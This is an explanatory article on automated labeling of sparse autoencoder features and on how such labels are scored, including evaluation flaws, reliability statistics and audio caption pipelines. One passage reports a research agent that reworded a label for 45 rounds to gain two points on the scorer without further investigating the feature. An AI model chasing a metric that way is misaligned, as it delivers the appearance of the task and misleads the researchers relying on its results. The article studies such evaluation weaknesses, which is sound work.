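# Automated feature labeling when people cannot easily check the evidence

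## How features are labeled automatically and how the labels are scored

In automated feature labeling, one AI model writes short descriptions of what the internal parts of another AI model respond to. It is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from the numbers inside it. One motive is safety, since a model's output may not reveal whether the model is relying on a biased shortcut or being deceptive. A large model has far more internal parts than people can examine by hand, so researchers have used other models for most of this work since 2023.

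When the model under study processes text, a person who doubts a feature's description can check it in seconds by reading the passages behind it. Researchers have since applied automated labeling to networks that process sound, medical images and protein sequences. Checking these descriptions can take careful listening or specialist training, and sometimes nobody does it. The labeling model may also misinterpret the material. People then rely largely on automatic scores to decide whether to trust the descriptions, and the scoring procedures come mostly from work on text.

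### Features, sparse autoencoders and activating examples

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Early interpretability work studied single neurons, each of which is one position in that list. But most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they become active in largely unrelated contexts. Many researchers now suspect that meaningful properties correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A *feature* is a direction or unit inside the network whose activation researchers treat as a sign of some property of the input.

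A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the activations x of one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that x̂ closely matches x. It also pushes most entries of f to zero, so the SAE has to describe each input with a few active entries out of thousands. Each entry of f is one feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-9b that turns 3,584 numbers per token into 16,384 features. Other SAEs have more than 260,000 features, and typically fewer than 1% of them are active on a given input.

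Sparsity makes a feature more likely to stand for a single concept, but training does not name the feature. To find a name, researchers collect *activating examples*, which are inputs or parts of inputs on which the feature is active, and look for what they share. Kim and colleagues describe a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which seems to respond to mathematics, and another active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which seems to respond to spelling mistakes.

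### From examples to a label

The automated version of this search goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active, together with the activations, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported in its announcement that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8 and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It also listed limits that still apply. A neuron may represent a concept people have no word for, and even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation, which may not hold on unfamiliar text.

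Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which first circulated in 2024. Their code, a library named delphi, became a common starting point for others. The pipeline has three steps.

They first ran the model over a sample of 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. The choice of text affects which features can be labeled. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the sample.

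For each remaining feature, Paulo and colleagues picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and passed them to the *labeler*, the AI model that writes the label. They used Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt put the active tokens between markers, listed how strongly the feature responded to each, and asked for a concise description. A million labels made this way cost about $200. When the labeler received only the excerpts with the strongest activations, its labels were specific but missed much of what the feature did at lower strengths. Excerpts from the whole range gave labels with better coverage, but some were too broad to be informative.

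The last step is to score the label on fresh examples. A *scorer*, which may be the same model as the labeler or a different one, uses the label to predict where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating examples per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 *negative examples*, on which the feature is inactive.

### The detection test and its arithmetic

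In a *detection test* the scorer reads the label and a set of new examples and answers, for each, whether the feature is active on it. Every answer falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, the scorer answers yes and the feature is active), false positives (FP, yes but inactive), false negatives (FN, no but active) and true negatives (TN, no and inactive). The usual scores follow from these counts:

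recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Recall is the share of activating examples that the scorer accepts. Precision is the share of accepted examples on which the feature is active. F1 combines the two and is low when either is low. Balanced accuracy averages the scorer's accuracy on activating and non-activating examples, and random guessing gives an expected 0.5 whatever the proportion of each.

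If the scorer gives a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative example, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

A label's score can depend heavily on the choice of negatives. Suppose a feature in a speech model is active when pitch rises at the end of a question, and the labeler has called it "a person speaking". The test has five activating clips and five negatives. If the negatives are music and barking dogs, the scorer accepts all five questions and rejects the rest, so the label gets a perfect score. If the negatives are instead five clips of people making statements without a rise in pitch, the scorer answers yes to all ten clips,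 because someone is speaking in each, and is wrong about five of them.

| Test | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A person speaking", negatives of music and dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "A person speaking", negatives of other speech | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| A scorer that always answers yes, any negatives | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

An F1 value means little unless the reader knows what a scorer would get by answering yes every time, without using the label or the examples. If a share p of the test examples are positives, this baseline is 2p / (1 + p). It is 0.67 when half the examples are positives, and 0.89 when there are twenty positives and five negatives.

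Balanced accuracy can miss an overly broad label when a feature is rarely active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe a neuron that responds to pets and carries the label "animal". On six animal pictures, three of them pets, the label gets recall 1 and precision 0.5, just like the speech label above. They also tested whether 18 metrics fall when a label is made to cover twice as many inputs as it should. For rarely active features, balanced accuracy and AUROC hardly moved. Suppose ten of 10,000 clips activate a feature, and its label fits those ten and ten others. Because the ten mistakes are a tiny share of the 9,990 negatives, balanced accuracy is 0.9995, while F1 is only 0.67. On a small balanced set with difficult negatives, however, balanced accuracy gives a clearer warning than F1.

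### Simulation

The *simulation test* is the original method of Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token, and the researchers compute the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages, and the sums run over all tokens. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between predictions and activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Simulation is a harder test of a label than detection, because the scorer has to find the right token and predict how strongly the feature activates on it relative to the others.

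Simulation also costs more than detection: Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation and $588 with detection. They also introduced an intermediate test, *fuzzing*, in which some tokens are marked and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their text, fuzzing scores matched the ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

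To save money, researchers usually run simulation on a mix of random passages and the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that Pearson correlation detects over-broad labels when the test examples are a fair sample, but fails to detect them on this mix. The mix over-represents the strongest passages so heavily that the score comes close to measuring recall alone.

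### Choosing the negatives

Most pipelines draw negatives at random. An SAE feature is active in a tiny fraction of text, so a random passage usually differs from the activating ones in subject, style and vocabulary, and even a vague label is enough to tell them apart. Paulo and colleagues said the selection of negatives needed more work.

A harder test draws its negatives from passages that activate similar features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores each label against up to 50 random negatives and, separately, against up to 50 passages on which a feature with a similar direction is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a score based entirely on such comparisons, because labelers often give many features the same description. In one set of annotations, 101 features share the label "plural nouns", which can't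 adequately describe each of them.

A set of negative examples can rule out only the alternative labels that someone thought to test. For the rising-pitch feature, statements spoken at a flat pitch rule out "a person speaking" but not "someone asks a question." Ruling out the second label also requires questions that end on a falling pitch, as many English questions with "where" or "why" do.

Negatives can also be recognizable without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. The negatives in those runs had more marks than the positives, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the negatives, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 500 features of GPT-2 small without using the labels. The language models that did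 the original scoring reached 0.838. When Chen evened out the marks, the rule dropped to chance, but the score of the one original scorer he could rerun barely changed, so that scorer had probably not used the cue. Chen also did not find that the cue had put features in the wrong order. Still, a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if counting marks gives 0.97. Chen recommends reporting the result of the best label-free rule beside every score, and repeating the test with labels shuffled among features. On text windows that he cut to remove such cues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right label and at 0.013 with a shuffled one.

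### Tests that do without the label or without the input

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an *intruder test*, meant to judge a feature without depending on the labeler's skill. The judge sees five examples, four on which the feature is active and one on which it is not, and picks the odd one out without seeing a label. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers judged 56 features of a small language model themselves and were right 65% of the time, and 78% on the examples with the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on the same features was close to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.85. If a feature passes, its examples have something recognizable in common, but the test does not show what that is. The choice of intruder matters as much as the choice of negatives does in detection, because a judge can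 pick out the dog among four spoken questions without noticing the pitch.

*Steering* means changing a feature's activation while the model runs and observing how the output changes. It tests whether the feature has the effect its label suggests, while the other tests measure only when the feature is active. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), an evaluator model rates how well a label matches text that the steered model produced with the feature amplified or switched off. Steering results can differ from activation results. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern. Conversely, Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested the GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 had scored highest and found no evidence that they had a causal role in the concepts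 their labels named. Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make almost any model repeat one kind of output, which then looks easy to interpret.

*Inter-rater agreement* measures how often people who judge the same items independently reach the same verdict. Raw percentages can mislead because *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* points out that even people who classify at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each approve 80% of labels and agree on 80% of them, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. When Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose text features, kappa between pairs ranged from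 0.48 to 0.66. With crowds of paid raters, researchers also need an estimator that allows for unreliable raters. Even high agreement does not show that raters are right, because they may miss the same evidence, such as a rise in pitch that neither hears.

### What pipelines use now

Labeling in 2026 still follows the steps of 2023 and 2024, but with newer models and more varied scoring. The simplest setups remain common. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), GPT-4o receives a label with ten of the strongest activating examples and fifteen random ones, and marks which examples fit the label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both to write labels of at most 20 words and to score them. To score a label, it guesses which band of activation strength each document came from, and the score is the correlation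 between the guessed and true ranks.

Other methods try to keep labeling and scoring separate. The pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes its labeling and scoring text from different articles. It has a Qwen model write the labels and a Mistral model score them, then swaps the two models. Kim and colleagues compare three labelers from different companies and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. Puri and colleagues, in *FADE* (2025), replace the single score with four, one of them based on steering, after finding that methods with a single metric often give misleading labels. Agents, such as those in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), propose a label, test it on ordinary, borderline and adversarial cases, and revise it.

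This variety makes scores hard to compare across papers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben et al., 2026) varied the pipeline's settings and found that they affected the scores more than the SAE's design did.

### When the evidence is hard to inspect

All these tests assume that whoever examines an example perceives what is in it. That assumption is mostly safe for text but often not for sound, and the rising-pitch feature shows where it can fail.

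Many labelers can't take sound as input, so a *captioner*, a model that turns sound or images into text, first describes each clip. If it writes "a woman speaks" for both questions and statements, the captions leave out the pitch, and "a person speaking" is about the best label anyone could write from them. A labeler that does take sound may still pick up the words but miss the pitch, with the same result.

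Now suppose the labeler produces the correct label, "pitch rises at the end of a question". The scorer has to tell five such clips from five flat statements. If it can't detect pitch, it will guess or answer yes every time, and balanced accuracy will be around 0.5. The wrong label got the same score from a scorer with perfect hearing, and a feature with no consistent pattern would get it too. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the captioner, the labeler, the scorer or the feature is at fault. Kim and colleagues raise this problem for text, where a low score already mixes defects of the SAE with defects of the labeler, and poor perception adds more possible causes. The intruder test rules out the labeler as a cause, but a judge that can't detect pitch will fail it as well.

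High scores can mislead for a related reason. If the labeler and scorer rely on the same captioner, and it writes "phone call" whenever a recording has a certain hiss, then a feature that responds to the hiss will get the label "phone calls". That label will score well because it predicts the activations, even though nobody in the clips is on the phone. Scores can be too high even when everyone can read the evidence. On text, Kim and colleagues found that thresholds on automatic scores classified 58% of the incoherent features in their reference set as well explained.

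With text, a human reader can catch such errors, and the correlations between automatic scores and human ratings give some reason to trust the scores. Neither safeguard necessarily works for a chest X-ray or a protein sequence. A rater who can't interpret the evidence may rely on the label instead. Even experts reading plain text can do this. In Kim and colleagues' study, one of the three researchers read the machine-written descriptions before the examples and later had to reverse three judgments.

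Two kinds of outside check help locate the fault. A *known-answer control* is a test item whose correct answer the experimenter already knows, such as a synthetic clip to which the experimenter added a pitch rise. If a scorer fails on such clips, its scores for labels that mention pitch provide little information. *External ground truth* consists of annotations that people or instruments made independently of the labeling pipeline, such as protein database entries or phoneme alignments, which record the speech sound at each moment of a recording. Researchers can compute a feature's precision and recall directly against these annotations, without using a model to interpret the examples, but only for properties that someone has already annotated.

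## Text features, where people can check the evidence

Text features show how good automated labels are when people can easily perceive the evidence. If a fault appears in the labels for text features, a researcher who later finds it in those for audio or X-ray features can't blame the type of data alone.

### A manual check of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked in the SPAR research program in fall 2025, checked the labels of the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels with the delphi library. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activations, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear limits, fit into two short sentences and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of these requirements.

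Only two of these labels were factually wrong. One was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Seven others were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the passages that activate a feature when its effect on the next word would have explained it better. Feature 11, for example, seems to predict a word related to applications, and delphi missed this because it does not examine which words a feature promotes. Three labels were accurate but hard to use, such as an 89-word list of weekdays and time ranges where 14 words would have been enough.

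The 38% failure rate reflects a demanding standard, and it is only a rough figure. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the labels themselves, and even if every judgment were correct, a random sample of 50 would leave a 95% range of about 26% to 52%.

The next experiment is harder to interpret. Interpretability experts wrote labels for 27 features after trying their own prompts and steering the model. Their labels scored 58% on the detection test, while delphi's scored 85%. For one feature, delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5%. The experts' label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every passage containing "so far" fits both labels, so the scorer probably had trouble applying the longer one.

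Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. A feature's strongest examples often look tidy, but over 98% of its activations are weaker and noisier, and a short sentence can't cover them well. The numbers are equally consistent with the scorer giving short, simple labels higher scores, whether or not they are complete. A script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both delphi and an agent the researchers had built to investigate features more carefully. The agent once reworded a label for 45 rounds to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further.

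### How closely models and people agree

Models and people agree better when they don't have to apply a label, as in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, where the judge only picks the odd one out. The two researchers compared their own results on 40 features, with three to five tests per feature, and their accuracies correlated at 0.87. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracies correlated about as well with one researcher's, at 0.86, but less well with the other's, at 0.69.

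People mostly found the features easier to interpret than the models did, which suggests that the models were not picking up patterns too convoluted for a human reader. But one model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A researcher who used only this model would conclude that most of the features have no pattern, even though the passages are in plain English and people usually find the intruder.

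In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which features of a language model best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 read the 20 tokens that activate each feature most strongly, with a little context, and sorted the feature into one of five categories: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction or other. Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked its labels for 500 features per layer. Guo, Wu and Yiu report a kappa of 0.81 and say that the students relabeled 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic.

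Agreement is lower in the paper's detailed breakdown for one layer. The students kept only 82% of the semantic features in that category and moved half of the rest to "other", the category for features with no consistent pattern. Across all five categories, they agreed with GPT-4 on 79% of features, a kappa of about 0.73. The figure of 0.81 may instead describe how well the students agreed with each other. Either way, sorting features into five broad categories is easier than deciding whether a specific label is right.

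Guo and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus relabel 200 features. Its kappa with GPT-4 was 0.84 overall and 0.87 for the semantic category, compared with 0.78 between the students and GPT-4 for that category. Closer agreement between models is what one would expect if they share blind spots, and the researchers accept that their checks can't rule this out. Their analysis can tolerate some error, since semantic features were still the best predictors of brain activity when they changed 20% of the categories at random. But a wrong label could still mislead someone who relies on a single feature.

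### High scores from untrained networks

An automatic score can also be high when the network under study has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They took the Pythia models, which are transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of processing. In a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

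They trained SAEs on all of these networks, and Llama 3.1 70B labeled and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In smaller models, the trained version stood out more from the randomized one.

The labels for the random networks need not have been wrong. A random network still turns each token into a consistent vector, and an SAE can find a direction for it. A label such as "the word 'serendipitous'" may then predict the feature's activations very well. To tell such simple features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

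H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active on one token only has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on 16 tokens has 4 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

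Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. The control's near-chance result shows that the test gives low scores when there is no pattern to describe. But a high average score is not evidence that the network learned the patterns in training. They recommend running the same pipeline on a randomized network for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for SAEs in which some parts keep random values throughout training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

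### Scores that change with the sample

A score is also of little use if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

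The numerator is the variance from lasting differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. An ICC near 0 means that scores of the same feature differ about as much as scores of different features, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers call values under 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

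| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Labeler | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

*ICC for Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B.*

Rewording a label hardly changes its simulation or detection score, which suggests that the scores depend on the label's meaning. However, drawing new examples from the same text collection changes the ranking of features almost completely. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. A low ICC across text collections is less concerning, because a feature may really be specific to encyclopedias or computer code. But scores were also unstable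 between the Pile and C4, which Van der Ben and colleagues treat as similar general web text.

The top-scoring features can change from draw to draw even when the average score barely moves. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but the top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as random picks would. Choosing the "most interpretable" features from a single run for closer study is therefore largely a matter of luck.

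Averaging several draws would make detection scores more reliable. By the standard Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of k draws has a reliability of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. For simulation, the ICC is around zero, so no number of draws would be enough. Some of the instability may arise because the features are similar in quality, which lowers the ICC. The study used only one scorer and one layer per model. Van der Ben and colleagues want to keep automatic scores because no other method covers as many features, but they ask researchers to report how many draws they made and at least one measure of stability.

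Their results for fuzzing are puzzling. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed, although it was the test that best matched human ratings in the work of Paulo and colleagues. Agreement with people in one setup evidently does not guarantee stable scores in another.

### One label for many features

A label can be true and have a stable score but still not identify its feature, because other features may have the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann counted the labels in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M and found only 235 different ones. 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other feature. People wrote these labels, so poor automated labeling can't explain the repetition.

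McCann expresses the loss in bits. Singling out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" come from 18 different layers, and in their notes the annotators linked some of them to algebra and others to scientific writing.

The usual detection test can't reveal the problem, because two features with the same label get the same score if they are active on the same test passages. McCann proposes showing a judge pairs of passages, where one activates the feature and the other activates a similar feature instead. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not run this test, which would need roughly 32 times as many model calls as ordinary detection.

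The 82% figure may be too high for SAEs in general. The set comes from a project on how features combine into circuits, and its most common labels are mostly about singular and plural. Shared labels are not always a defect, since features in different layers may respond to the same thing. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but did not test any.

### Tests aimed at particular faults

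Several of these faults need tests of their own. *FADE*, the evaluation method of Puri and colleagues, has four separate scores. For *clarity*, a language model writes new passages from the label, and the score measures how consistently they activate the feature more strongly than ordinary passages do. For the next two scores the model rates natural passages for the presence of the labeled concept. *Responsiveness* measures how well the feature's activation separates passages with the concept from passages without it. *Purity* is the average precision, which falls when passages without the concept also activate the feature strongly. The fourth score, *faithfulness*, uses steering:

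faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of the model's outputs that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength. If the concept appears in 5% of outputs with the feature off and in 24% at the most effective steering strength, faithfulness is (0.24 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or 0.2.

Different faults lower different scores, as four of the features that Puri and colleagues examined show:

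| Feature and label | Scores that fall |
|---|---|
| Responds to the expression "under someone's belt", label says "belt" | Clarity |
| Responds to "each" but also to many unrelated words | Clarity, purity |
| Has several meanings, label gives the main one | Purity |
| Label is too broad | Responsiveness, purity |

Neuronpedia's labels for an SAE with about 16,000 features averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. Puri and colleagues raised these averages to 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69 with a revised prompt and different preprocessing of the text. Faithfulness stayed at about 0.2 with these changes, but reached 0.29 for labels based on the words a feature promotes. Delphi lacked this information for seven of the features in the manual check. Labels based on promoted words had lower clarity because they don't describe what activates the feature. To do well on all four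 scores, a label may have to describe both what activates a feature and what words it promotes.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address labels that are too broad or that give only one of several meanings in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They test each label on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, split the label into components, and revise it repeatedly. They report better labels, and their stricter test also exposed biases in existing methods. Parkhamchuk and Payne's work suggests that the stricter test is essential, because their agent could also look for counterexamples but earned little reward from the scorer for doing so.

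Counterexamples are especially useful when a label names something abstract. Researchers have looked for "reasoning" features by comparing texts that reason step by step with texts that don't. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) concludes that features found this way can instead reflect simpler patterns that accompany reasoning. The label "reasoning" could still pass an ordinary detection test, because those patterns appear in the same texts.

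None of this makes the scores more stable. In tests by Van der Ben and colleagues, purity in particular was as sensitive as simulation to which examples were drawn. FADE also uses language models as judges, and these have their own biases. Puri and colleagues warn that such a model may treat a feature for a concept in English as representing the concept itself, but describe its counterpart in another language as specific to that language.

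### The same sentence in another script

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether labels hold across languages and alphabets. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning. Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian, and added paraphrases that native speakers had checked.

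Karne studied Gemma-3-27B, using feature labels from Neuronpedia. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Such features probably respond to meaning, because the two texts share no words or letters. Karne kept only features whose labels described content, such as "airport" or "political leaders", and then checked whether each was also active on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often the features were inactive on those versions.

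| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Most features carry over to Serbian, whereas on unrelated sentences they failed to activate 77% to 96% of the time. But in layer 53 they failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English, and on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin script (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). One feature labeled "airport" was active on a sentence about Timbuktu that ends by mentioning its airport. It activated on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian one.

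The comparison between the two alphabets is the stronger result. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, so the low miss rates in those languages are partly a result of the selection, and the factor of four is an upper bound. The selection gave neither Serbian alphabet an advantage. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite led to nearly the same ratio, as did an analysis that ignored the labels. The gap therefore comes from the features, and a more skilled labeler would not remove it. The rarity of Serbian Cyrillic on the web may explain the gap, but Karne did not test that explanation.

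However, a feature that counts as a miss may still have been active on an earlier word, because Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence. The same pattern appeared in two smaller Gemma models, but Karne did not test the labels on other model families.

Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand, working alone and knowing which alphabet each involved. The label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 92% of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For instance, one feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In cases like this, the label was already incomplete before the alphabet changed. The inspection covered only misses, so it can't show how often the concept was present when a feature did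 respond to Serbian.

Labelers could see examples in several languages, as Karne suggests, and then describe where a feature stops responding. With the usual examples, even a careful reader would probably approve the "airport" label, or a "deception" label for a feature that responds mainly to English. Karne could find the misses without reading any activating examples, because translators had already established that the sentences meant the same thing.

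## Audio features labeled from captions

A captioner can describe each activating example, so the labeler only has to find what the captions have in common. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) developed this method in *AND* for neurons in networks that classify sounds. In 2026, two teams applied it to SAE features, one in speech models and the other in a chatbot that answers questions about audio.

The method can work well when a sound has an everyday name. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks that sort recordings into 50 classes, such as "cow" and "pouring water". Each neuron in the last layer stands for one class, so its correct label is known. For the most accurate network, they labeled all 50 neurons correctly by choosing the class name whose match with the captions best tracked each neuron's activations. When the language model Llama 2 instead picked the name from a summary of the captions, only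 72% of the labels were correct. The same change lowered accuracy from 76% to 52% for the second network and from 58% to 16% for the third.

The summaries covered fewer recordings than the direct comparison did, which may explain part of the gap, and Llama 2 is weak by current standards. But both 2026 pipelines also rely on a summary of captions, and neither team reports a similar control.

### From active frames to a label

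*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) studied Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learns from speech without transcripts by filling in masked parts of recordings. Both models divide sound into 20-millisecond frames. For each frame, an SAE turns 768 numbers into 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active.

To label a feature, Aparin and colleagues take the frames in which its activation exceeds 0.1, join them and cut the result into 2-second chunks. A captioner describes each chunk, and GPT-4o mini merges the captions into one label. Some labels are specific, such as "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", but for both models the most common labels are about speech in general. One feature that responds to the sound "ba" is labeled "a man is speaking".

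Joining the frames already makes such a label likely. A 2-second chunk holds 100 frames. If each "ba" lasts a tenth of a second, the chunk contains 20 of them, perhaps from 20 different sentences and several speakers. Aparin and colleagues describe the same problem for a feature that responds to the vowel "A". Its chunks contain different people making one isolated sound, which the captioner may mistake for a conversation.

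Joining the active frames also removes the audio around them. Two HuBERT features respond to the beginning and the end of speech. Aparin and colleagues found them by averaging spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread over frequency and time, in 1-second windows around the active frames. The caption pipeline removes the silence before the first word, so even a perfect captioner couldn't tell the beginning of speech from the middle. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps some of this context by giving the labeler 1-second clips with the relevant moment near the middle.

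Another cause is that most of the recordings are speech, and the pipeline treats an activation just above 0.1 like a very strong one. Suppose a feature is strongly active during 10 seconds of birdsong and weakly active during 36 seconds (1%) of an hour of speech. The birdsong then fills 5 chunks and the speech fills 18. A summary of the 23 captions will probably mention people talking, even though the feature responds far more strongly to birds. Aparin and colleagues warn that small but frequent activations can hide rarer sounds in this way.

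Finally, the captioner never learned to describe speech sounds. Xu, Liu and colleagues designed it to be small and fast, with 11 million parameters compared with 170 million in the model it imitates (*Efficient Audio Captioning with Encoder-Level Knowledge Distillation*, 2024). They trained it on 10-second excerpts from two collections of captioned recordings, AudioCaps and Clotho. Drossos, Lipping and Virtanen excluded recordings tagged as speech when they assembled Clotho (*Clotho*, 2019). They also removed transcribed words from the captions, along with words such as "French" that describe what a speaker is saying. AudioCaps annotators could watch the video each sound came from, so some of their captions may describe things that aren't audible.

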